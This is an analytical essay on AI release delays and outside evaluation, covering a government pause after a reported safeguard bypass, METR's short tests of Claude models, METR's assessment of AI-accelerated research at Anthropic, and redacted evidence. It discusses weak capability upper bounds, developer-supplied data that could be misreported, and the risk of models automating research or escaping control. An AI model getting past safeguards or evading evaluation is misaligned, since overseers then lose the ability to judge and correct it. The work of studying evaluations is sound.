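But the public knew more about Mythos Preview than it would have known about a secret model. Anthropic published a long system card, AISI published two rounds of results, and METR and Epoch AI tested the model before the announcement. A developer that delays a release can still disclose a great deal, which keeps the public better informed without giving attackers access. Disclosure does much less to reduce the concentration of power, because the public still can't use the model.

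### The case for delay

The essay accepts that holding a model back reduces misuse in the short term, and supporters of the Mythos delay can start from there. Software defenders needed that time. Once a maker has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, later attackers cannot use it, so a temporary head start can have a lasting benefit. Epoch AI thought that if Mythos-level skills had been widely available, organisations would probably have had to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

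The author replies that the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models is quite low, and would have preferred a release soon after training. Gradual releases let many more defenders help and give society practice with each new level of ability, while a long delay may end in a sudden jump. These are reasonable points about the long run, but the author underrates the immediate danger. An attack on a hospital or a power company can do serious harm without being a global catastrophe. With thousands of newly discovered flaws to repair, the case for holding back Mythos Preview for a few months in 2026 seems stronger than the case against.

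The harm the author fears most was also less likely with this model. It requires a model that can take over AI research, and in April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers. Only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. Technical staff put their average productivity gain at about four times, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because research also depends on computing power. The company was less confident in this conclusion than in the equivalent one for any earlier model. The same delay would be harder to defend today, because METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before.

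Delay may also slow the competition between developers. When a company sells a model, its rivals can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers. The author considers this possibly the biggest drawback of early release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. Neither side has measured the effect, and it could be large enough to change the conclusion.

Restrictions on release may also be a first step towards slower development. The author takes this possibility seriously but wants people who hold that view to admit it, at least to themselves. The Fable 5 order is a partial example. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, so it may have interrupted some internal use, but the author thinks it did not slow development.

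### Judging the government's part

The government's choice about Fable 5 was harder than the outcome suggests. Anthropic considered the unrestricted version too dangerous for general sale, and the version it had just sold to the public differed only in its safeguards. A report that someone had got past those safeguards was therefore alarming, and most of the evidence that the bypass was harmless came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The 19-day pause added little to the gap between internal and public models, and it ended with a stronger safeguard.

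Anthropic's best reply is that the order implied too strict a standard. No developer can yet prevent every bypass, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds a narrow one would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. The order, an unpublished letter that took effect immediately, met none of those conditions. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. This suggests that a few days of testing beforehand might have made the order unnecessary.

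Selling one model with different safeguards for different customers avoids some of the conflict over delay. The public gets most of the model's general ability, and the developer can hold back the skill that worries it most. Outsiders still can't test the blocked skills on the public version, but in October Anthropic introduced three levels of reduced blocking that qualifying security professionals can apply for.

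## METR's short tests of new Claude models, June to November 2026

Between June and November 2026, METR published short summaries of its tests of four new Claude models: Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The summaries mainly concern the danger that a model could automate AI research and development (AI R&D) or dramatically speed it up. In March, METR could still give a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It gave none for Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, and its conclusions came to depend more on information from Anthropic.

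### The June test of Mythos 5

According to its summary of 9 June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR could not get an upper bound from these results and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to get one by testing alone.

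The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was also easy to beat. Anthropic's partners had been using a better version since April, so beating the early checkpoint does not show that Mythos 5 was better than the version they already had.

METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate a frontier research project lasting several weeks. METR based this on its tests, the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the company.

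### Why solved tasks cannot set a limit

A test reveals the limit of a model's ability only where the model fails. METR expected the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a steepness β of 1 in METR's formula. With that value, if a model solves a share p of a set of tasks that all have length T, its estimated 50% horizon is

h = T × p/(1 − p).

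The horizon is T multiplied by the ratio of solved tasks to failed ones. The table applies this formula to 38 tasks of equal length. Its numbers are only an illustration, because METR's tasks vary in length and METR did not publish how many Mythos 5 solved.

| Tasks solved, of 38 | Estimated 50% horizon, as a multiple of task length |
|---|---|
| 19 | 1 |
| 30 | 3.8 |
| 34 | 8.5 |
| 36 | 18 |
| 37 | 37 |
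| 38 | No upper limit |

Near the bottom of the table, one more solved task can double the estimate, and chance matters even more. If a model solves 36 of the 38 tasks, the 95% interval for its true failure rate runs from about 0.6% to 18%, so its horizon could be from 5 to 155 times the length of the tasks. If one of the two failures came from a faulty task, or a better scaffold would have prevented it, the upper limit on the horizon would be even weaker.

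Anthropic had the same problem. Its recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI R&D, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

Harder tasks would help, but they take time to build because people have to attempt them too. By November Kinniment and colleagues had a new set, on which the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The set came too late for the models released in September, so METR needed another way to assess them.

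### From METR's tests to Anthropic's data

METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and could read the model's reasoning. It based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about trends and earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it, and an interview with a staff member who tracks AI R&D. METR's own tests only complemented this evidence, whereas in June they had been the main part of the evaluation.

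One of METR's three tests, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. A faster run always scores better, so the test can distinguish between two models that both complete the task. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on it than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills useful for AI R&D, but thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for such tasks, in which case the result would overstate how much the model had improved at research in general.

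The other two tests depend more on judgement. Sunlight has a model do open-ended research and write a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) tests reasoning about concepts. Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level on both, which matched the impressions of the Anthropic researcher METR had interviewed. METR tentatively thought that feedback in much real AI research is slower, more expensive and less frequent than in tests, so researchers have to predict which experiments are worth running. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1, like Mythos 5, probably could not automate a frontier project lasting several weeks.

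Unlike a time horizon, this upper bound is based on a missing skill. A model that lacks a necessary skill cannot do the whole job, however long the programming tasks it can complete. The argument is reasonable for ruling out full automation but much weaker for ruling out a large speed-up, because a company's own researchers can supply the judgement while the model does everything else. METR did expect Mythos 5.1 to speed up research noticeably, and by more than Mythos Preview, but did not estimate by how much. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which METR suspected was too high.

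METR also had a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Readers cannot check this source, so they have to take a good deal on trust about the part of the assessment that is hardest to establish and most important for safety. METR may well have been right to use the source, since ignoring relevant evidence would have made its judgement worse.

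For Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, METR (2026) again had 10 business days. It used five tasks, including the speedrun and LMCA, to examine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI R&D at Anthropic. It also asked whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. No test of the finished model can answer this second question. The answer requires evidence about how fast research went inside Anthropic and why, and most of that evidence belongs to the company.

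The shift towards the developer's data was reasonable, because three tasks over two weeks could not cover as much as 212 benchmarks and months of use by Anthropic's own researchers. But this evidence is less independent, since Anthropic ran the benchmarks and answered the questionnaire itself. An evaluator could recover some independence by rerunning a random sample of the benchmarks. If a developer had misreported a fifth of the scores, ten reruns would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. Reruns would not reveal tests that the developer had run and left out, and a rerun can differ from the original for innocent reasons, as happened with OpenAI's o3.

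### How Anthropic used the results

In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) cites METR's testing as consistent with its own view that the model was on the expected trend. But METR based its conclusion partly on information from Anthropic, so the two conclusions are not fully independent.

In September Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI R&D and far from replacing the company's researchers. It wrote that external testing had produced consistent findings. METR had stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, though a reader could easily take Anthropic's statement about external testing as confirmation that the model was below its threshold for automated R&D.

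When METR examined that question with far more access, its findings were less reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This does not contradict the short summaries, which addressed a different question, but it shows that a statement that outside tests were "consistent" can settle little.

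### What "on trend" can rule out

A result on trend is good evidence that a model has not made a sudden leap. If METR has already assessed one model thoroughly and the next is a normal improvement on it, METR can reuse much of the earlier assessment, allowing for some growth in capabilities. Two weeks is too short for a completely new assessment, so this is a sensible way to use a two-week test.

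METR's tests in June could not distinguish an ordinary improvement from an extraordinary one. METR found its results "consistent with" a roughly on-trend advance, but without an upper bound they were also consistent with a much larger one. To rule out a leap, METR must have relied mostly on the additional evidence from Anthropic, which it described as a small amount.

Staying on trend also doesn't show that the next model is safe. In its GPT-5 report, METR wrote that its concern would rise at a time horizon of about 40 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model line that starts at 16 hours passes 40 hours in less than five months while staying on trend. METR's newer tasks give lower figures, so the two scales do not match and this is not a forecast for Claude. It shows only that an argument from the trend needs an expiry date, which METR's projection for OpenAI's models had and a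 bare statement that a model is on trend lacks.

Whether a model is on trend also depends on which trend line is used. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5.1 scored above the line fitted to the company's models from before Mythos Preview, by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic interpreted Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that raised the line without making it steeper. That may be correct, but the company had to redraw the line to fit the jump, and a developer that does this every time will always find its latest model on trend.

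The index is too imprecise to settle the matter over a few months. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00), and Mythos 5 scored 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46). METR's summaries of the two models are 84 days apart, so the difference of 2.5 points corresponds to about 11 points a year. METR's November chart of the index, on which dprkay based the comparison of checkpoints, showed a trend of 29 points a year, which would have made the difference 6.7 points. The intervals are wide enough to make either pace believable, although the two scores probably share some of their error, which would make the difference between them more certain than either score alone.

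A general index can also hide a jump in one skill. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was on its recent trend overall, while METR saw a possible above-trend gain on the speedrun. The speedrun result may matter more for the risk of automated AI research, if it reflects more than practice on similar tasks.

### The September snapshot of Mythos 5.2

METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released that model and Claude Fable 5.2. The observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier, and concerned a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on the speedrun, the questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI R&D but thought it unlikely.

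If an early snapshot was already much better than Fable 5.1, the released model almost certainly was too. The finding about automation is less certain to hold for the released model, because further training could have added the missing ability. Seven weeks is probably too short for a change that large, but the two versions of Mythos Preview differed in cybersecurity by the equivalent of several months of ordinary progress.

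METR openly stated how old its observations were and directed readers to its longer assessment, which used much more internal information. That assessment came out on 5 November, four days before the summary, so newer findings had already superseded the summary when it appeared.

The dates also show that a release reveals little about a developer's best model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, along with METR's summary of that model. METR's observations on a stronger model, an early Mythos 5.2, date from the next day, but the public did not have them for 47 days. Until then, anyone who judged Anthropic's capabilities by the Opus 5.5 documents underestimated them. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that delay hides growth in time horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

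### Who could change the text

METR does not accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a smaller one remains because METR needs the companies' cooperation to test their next models.

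For Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of each summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the draft, and METR signed off on the final text. METR's June summary of Mythos 5 does not mention these terms, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had the same rights then.

METR did other work in the same period under different conditions. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of Anthropic's safety argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. They expected the terms to be different in future.

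| METR's publication | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Review and edit METR's draft, subject to METR's final approval |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Review the text and withhold approval |
| October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | Redact any part or veto publication |
| November assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether important findings depended on it |

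Anthropic's formal powers over a review don't reliably show how it used them. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. In the November assessment, Anthropic had narrower rights but used them heavily. The November arrangement is the most useful of these to a reader because it at least shows where evidence is missing. If a company edits a draft and the evaluator accepts the changes, the published text may look complete even when an important qualification has been removed.

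### How long evaluators get

Ten business days is about the minimum for serious testing. METR's usual procedure for measuring a time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, so it would have used most of the time available for Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 and left little for following up a strange result or building a better scaffold.

OpenAI has given METR a similar amount of time. METR had three weeks with GPT-5. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had nine working days between receiving the first checkpoint and sending its preliminary report, and it received the final checkpoint partway through that period. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without some safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its coding software. This help can matter as much as extra days, because an evaluator that has to find the best set-up alone may run out of time before it sees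 the model's best performance.

METR has published three reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The companies were not involved, so METR could test the models only once they were public. The longest early access was METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, though METR was studying the company's research as a whole and not one model awaiting release.

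Critics complained in 2024 that AI companies barely used outside evaluators, which is no longer true of OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's list of reports supports the complaint for that time, with one on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and no other until August 2024, when METR reported on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already released in May. Since then METR has listed ten more reports made in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The more pressing problem now is that evaluators start late and have little time.

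### Testing during training

In July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluation group Apollo Research, and others argued that outside testing should begin while a model is still in training. They were responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had made a similar recommendation after testing GPT-5.

The case is particularly strong for the risk that METR was studying. Automated AI research would happen inside the company, so public release is the wrong deadline for testing for it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own research before its release, and the company treats that experience as its most important evidence that the model cannot replace them. This is good evidence, but a company can collect it only by giving the model work that would be dangerous if the model could replace its staff.

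Early testing would also require less new work from developers than it might seem. Anthropic already evaluates several snapshots during training and considers the trend across them when it assesses the final model's risk. Outsiders could test some of the same snapshots to see how fast the model was improving and to learn about models that the company never released.

One serious objection is that an unfinished model may fail because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so its failures are weak evidence of what it will be able to do a month later. Another is that evaluators are short of staff, and testing one model several times could leave them unable to test another. The first objection applies mainly to upper bounds on what a model can do. If an early snapshot succeeds at something dangerous, the company needs to know immediately, whatever the finished model is like.

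METR wrote down its observations 33 working days before Mythos 5.2 was released. That left enough time for three more ten-day tests, but the summary the public received on release day described the early snapshot. A short test of the final version, using the same tasks, would have shown how far the earlier conclusions still applied. It would also have taken less work than the first test, because METR already had the set-up and results to compare against.

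## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research, and by how much. METR measured how fast a series of models was improving, including some that Anthropic had not released, whereas in its short tests it had examined one model at a time. It published its assessment on 5 November.

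### What METR saw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or a little over six person-months in all. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. As usual, METR took no payment.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the amount of computation the company used for training in each area. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. Outsiders could not have learned most of this by testing a finished model.

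METR's access still had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more than it had expected. For this assessment, METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it could not rerun the benchmarks and relied only on Anthropic's records and researchers' accounts. This is a weakness because better elicitation can look like faster progress. If Anthropic had given newer models better scaffolds or larger budgets than older ones, scores would have risen faster than underlying ability.

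### How METR estimated the pace

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a score and a date. METR compared how fast the scores grew before and after October 2025. If they grew by b₁ points a year before that month and b₂ points a year afterwards, the acceleration is

b₂/b₁.

METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic therefore made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. METR's chart of the index shows a trend of 29 points a year. If that is the later pace, the earlier one was about 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI found for the best public models on its own scale.

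The interval understates the uncertainty. By Brinsa's account, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. It also leaves out uncertainty about the assumed distribution of task difficulty. The index has no natural unit, so someone has to decide how much harder one task is than another before comparing gains on hard tasks with gains on easy ones. When METR changed this assumption, it got ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

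When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the later growth is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poorer guide to general ability, and including them could hide some of a real acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic may also have sped up more than the others. It had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make its later growth look faster by comparison.

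These differences affect estimates of how far a company's unreleased models are ahead. The table assumes an earlier pace of 15 points a year and a release lag of four months.

| Analysis | Pace relative to before October 2025 | Index points hidden by a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 7.0 |
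| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 14.5 |

METR also used evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that it covered only well-specified tasks. These have a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade, unlike much of AI research.

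The figure of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. It is impossible to determine from the index alone whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the index's interval includes values well below and well above two.

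### What the unreleased models added

Someone who sees only the public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz doubted this but considered it a valid reading of the public data. Anthropic itself had interpreted Mythos Preview as a one-time jump.

A faster pace and a single jump are hard to tell apart at first. If the pace rose from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, a new model six months later would be 7 points above the old trend. A single 7-point jump in April 2026 would put it in the same place. By October 2026, models would be 14 points above the old trend if the pace had changed, but still only 7 points above it after a single jump. The 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone was almost 11 points wide, so one later model would not be enough to decide between the two. Several would help, and in October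 the newest ones were still available only inside the company.

METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump. This is probably the most valuable thing it learned from them. They affected the estimate less. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the ratio to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Both figures are well inside METR's interval, and the two calculations may have differed in other ways.

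To put a model on the trend line, METR also needed a date for it. An unreleased model has no release date, but METR could use the day Anthropic made the model available to most of its employees. These dates also show outsiders how long a company has had a model that the public has not seen. Every model on the trend line needs the same kind of date, because dating released models by their announcement and unreleased ones by their first internal use would make recent progress look faster than it was. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it, which at 29 points a year amounts to about 3.3 points.

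### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled, for example, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. That removes the most obvious alternative but does not establish that AI was the cause, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra points out that Anthropic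 redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the change to AI, so the 80% figure is much harder to check than the 1.9 figure.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Cotra explains why in several steps. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better algorithms. Let c be the yearly growth from computation and s the growth from algorithms. To double the total while c stays the same, growth from algorithms has to rise to 2(c + s) − c, which is

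2 + c/s

times its old value. If c is between half of s and equal to s, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up, and AI's share of it, are uncertain.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour when computation for experiments is fixed. Labour must then increase 4 to 9 times for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at a rough figure of 10 times.

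Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures are uncertain, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is one third instead of one half, the requirement rises from 4–9 times to 8–27 times. If it is two thirds, the requirement falls to about 3–5 times.

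The calculation is still a good reason not to read staff surveys as measurements of progress. An experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may have to wait for a training run. Anthropic had already allowed for this in April when it judged how much Mythos Preview sped up its research.

### The November update on public models

On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on public models, which reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

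The update also included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

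Given these results, the assessment's "twice as fast" could mean that Anthropic's models are improving very quickly at tasks with checkable answers while its researchers still choose which questions to study. METR's interviews support this interpretation. Employees mostly described AI helping people with their research, although they saw early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. From the assessment alone, readers would have learned little about how well the models did on tasks that require judgement.

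The update does not independently confirm that the pace of progress has doubled. METR had previously found doubling times of about four months for the period since 2024, and 89 days, or just under three months, on its enlarged set of tasks. If the pace had doubled from either of those, time horizons would now double every two months or less, much faster than the measured 3.6 months. The measured pace is 1.9 times as fast as the original seven-month trend, but most of that change happened before October 2025.

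Several differences could explain the gap between the two results. The update covers more than one developer, and METR's index analysis also found a smaller acceleration when it included all developers. A trend fitted over a long period may respond slowly to a recent change, and the new tasks make comparison with older doubling times uncertain. Index points and doublings of the time horizon are also different units, so one measure can accelerate more than the other. Still, anyone with access only to public models would have had good reason to think that progress was fast and steady, and little reason to think that one company had doubled its pace.

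The update has the advantage that METR ran the tests itself, on models that other evaluators can also use, and compared the results with people's work. Anyone who doubts a result can try to repeat it, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with the scores of its unreleased models. But tests of finished models cannot show whether they improved because of hiring, computation, AI assistance or something else, so METR needed the internal records to study the causes.

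### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

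This is consistent with METR's finding, because Google DeepMind was describing different models on a different index, and one developer can speed up while another does not. A ratio of 1.4 for all developers together is roughly what one might expect if some had accelerated as much as Anthropic and others hardly at all. But Google DeepMind was judging its own progress, whereas an outside team did the analysis at Anthropic. Google DeepMind also had to explain one above-trend model as a special case, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview before METR's later data made that explanation less convincing.

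The figure for code changes is weak evidence either way. A person may steer nearly every change and still complete several times as many in a day. A steady index is also compatible with a large contribution from AI, because a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace if good ideas are becoming harder to find. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October statement unless the help was recent or mainly kept progress on trend.

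### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks as well as its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Losing the bottleneck analysis is serious because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and that conclusion matters more for the future than the exact pace in October. Readers who expect a shortage of computation or good research ideas to slow Anthropic down cannot see how METR weighed those possibilities.

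Readers can still check some things:

- They can examine METR's account of the index analysis, including the alternative assumptions and the much lower ratio for all developers.
- They can fit their own trend to the scores of released models and see whether it shows a jump or a steeper slope.
- METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions depend on hidden material.
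- If Anthropic later releases some of the models, outsiders can test whether they are as capable as the internal scores implied.

The redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. METR's own team was not unanimous. This is a reason to let more people see the evidence, since another competent team might have reached a different figure from it.

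Anthropic gave a good reason for the redactions, but it may not explain all of them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but said that the details could show other labs how to go faster. If publication did speed up competitors, it would add to the danger that METR was studying. But the same details are commercially valuable, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions Anthropic made for safety. The main finding was bad news for the company in some ways, but Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

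In September, Cotra (2026) had objected more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra argued that researchers still have to develop those standards, and cannot do so if they have to rely on other people's private judgement. This seems right for such a young field. A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential because outsiders broadly know what the auditor checks and what counts as a failure. METR had no comparable standard, and it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

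Evidence can also go to more people without becoming public. Mowshowitz supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A second evaluator could also review the same records and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Agreement between the two would reassure readers considerably, even if neither evaluator could publish the data.

### METR's terms for assessing unreleased models

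METR piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon before setting out its terms for this kind of work in October 2026. It also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Its approach to transparency, published on 14 October, governed the redactions at Anthropic and gave METR the right to disclose them and to state whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also had sole control over its methods and conclusions in that assessment.

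METR's right to disclose redactions gives Anthropic some reason to limit them, because readers criticize an assessment when they learn that most of its best evidence is missing, as happened with this one. But disclosing a redaction doesn't show readers how strong the missing evidence was, so they have to trust METR on that.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information, understand its systems about as well as it does, and publish reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company. When it published the update,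 Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The assessment was weakest on repeatability, because METR relied on scores that Anthropic had produced. If METR had run even a few benchmarks on the unreleased models, the results would have shown whether Anthropic had tested old and new versions the same way.

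Working inside the company made METR's findings unusually current. METR published its conclusions about October 2026 a week after its staff finished their work, whereas its early time horizon for Mythos Preview had appeared 73 days after Anthropic's employees started using that model. An evaluator who is already inside can study a model as soon as staff begin to use it, whether or not the company plans to release it. For now, this access depends on the company's consent. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and a developer can choose to assess its own progress instead, as Google DeepMind did in October.

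## Anthropic's risk reports: one safety argument for several models

On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report, the same day it published its findings on the pace of the company's research. Anthropic uses these reports to explain why it considers the danger from its models acceptable. It studies one or two of its most capable models in detail and applies the conclusions to others, including some it has not released.

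### The reuse argument

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The developer has assessed model A and found that it cannot do X, where X is something dangerous, such as replacing the company's researchers.
2. Model B is no more capable than model A in the skills that X needs.
3. Model B therefore cannot do X.

European rules allow a version of this argument, with A as the reference model. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the argument's strength depends on how well the developer can support them. The premise about A is an upper bound, so it needs thorough elicitation. The comparison with B is easier to get wrong, because developers often compare models by an overall score, while X may depend on a few specific skills.

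The argument works best when B is clearly weaker than A, though both models must be compared in the same set-up. A change of harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by up to 80 points, so a weaker model in a good set-up may succeed where a stronger one failed in a poor set-up. Price can also matter. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for its models to replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost of employing them. If model A could do the work only at ten times the cost of employing them, it would not meet this condition, but a slightly weaker model that could still do the work at a tenth of A's price would.

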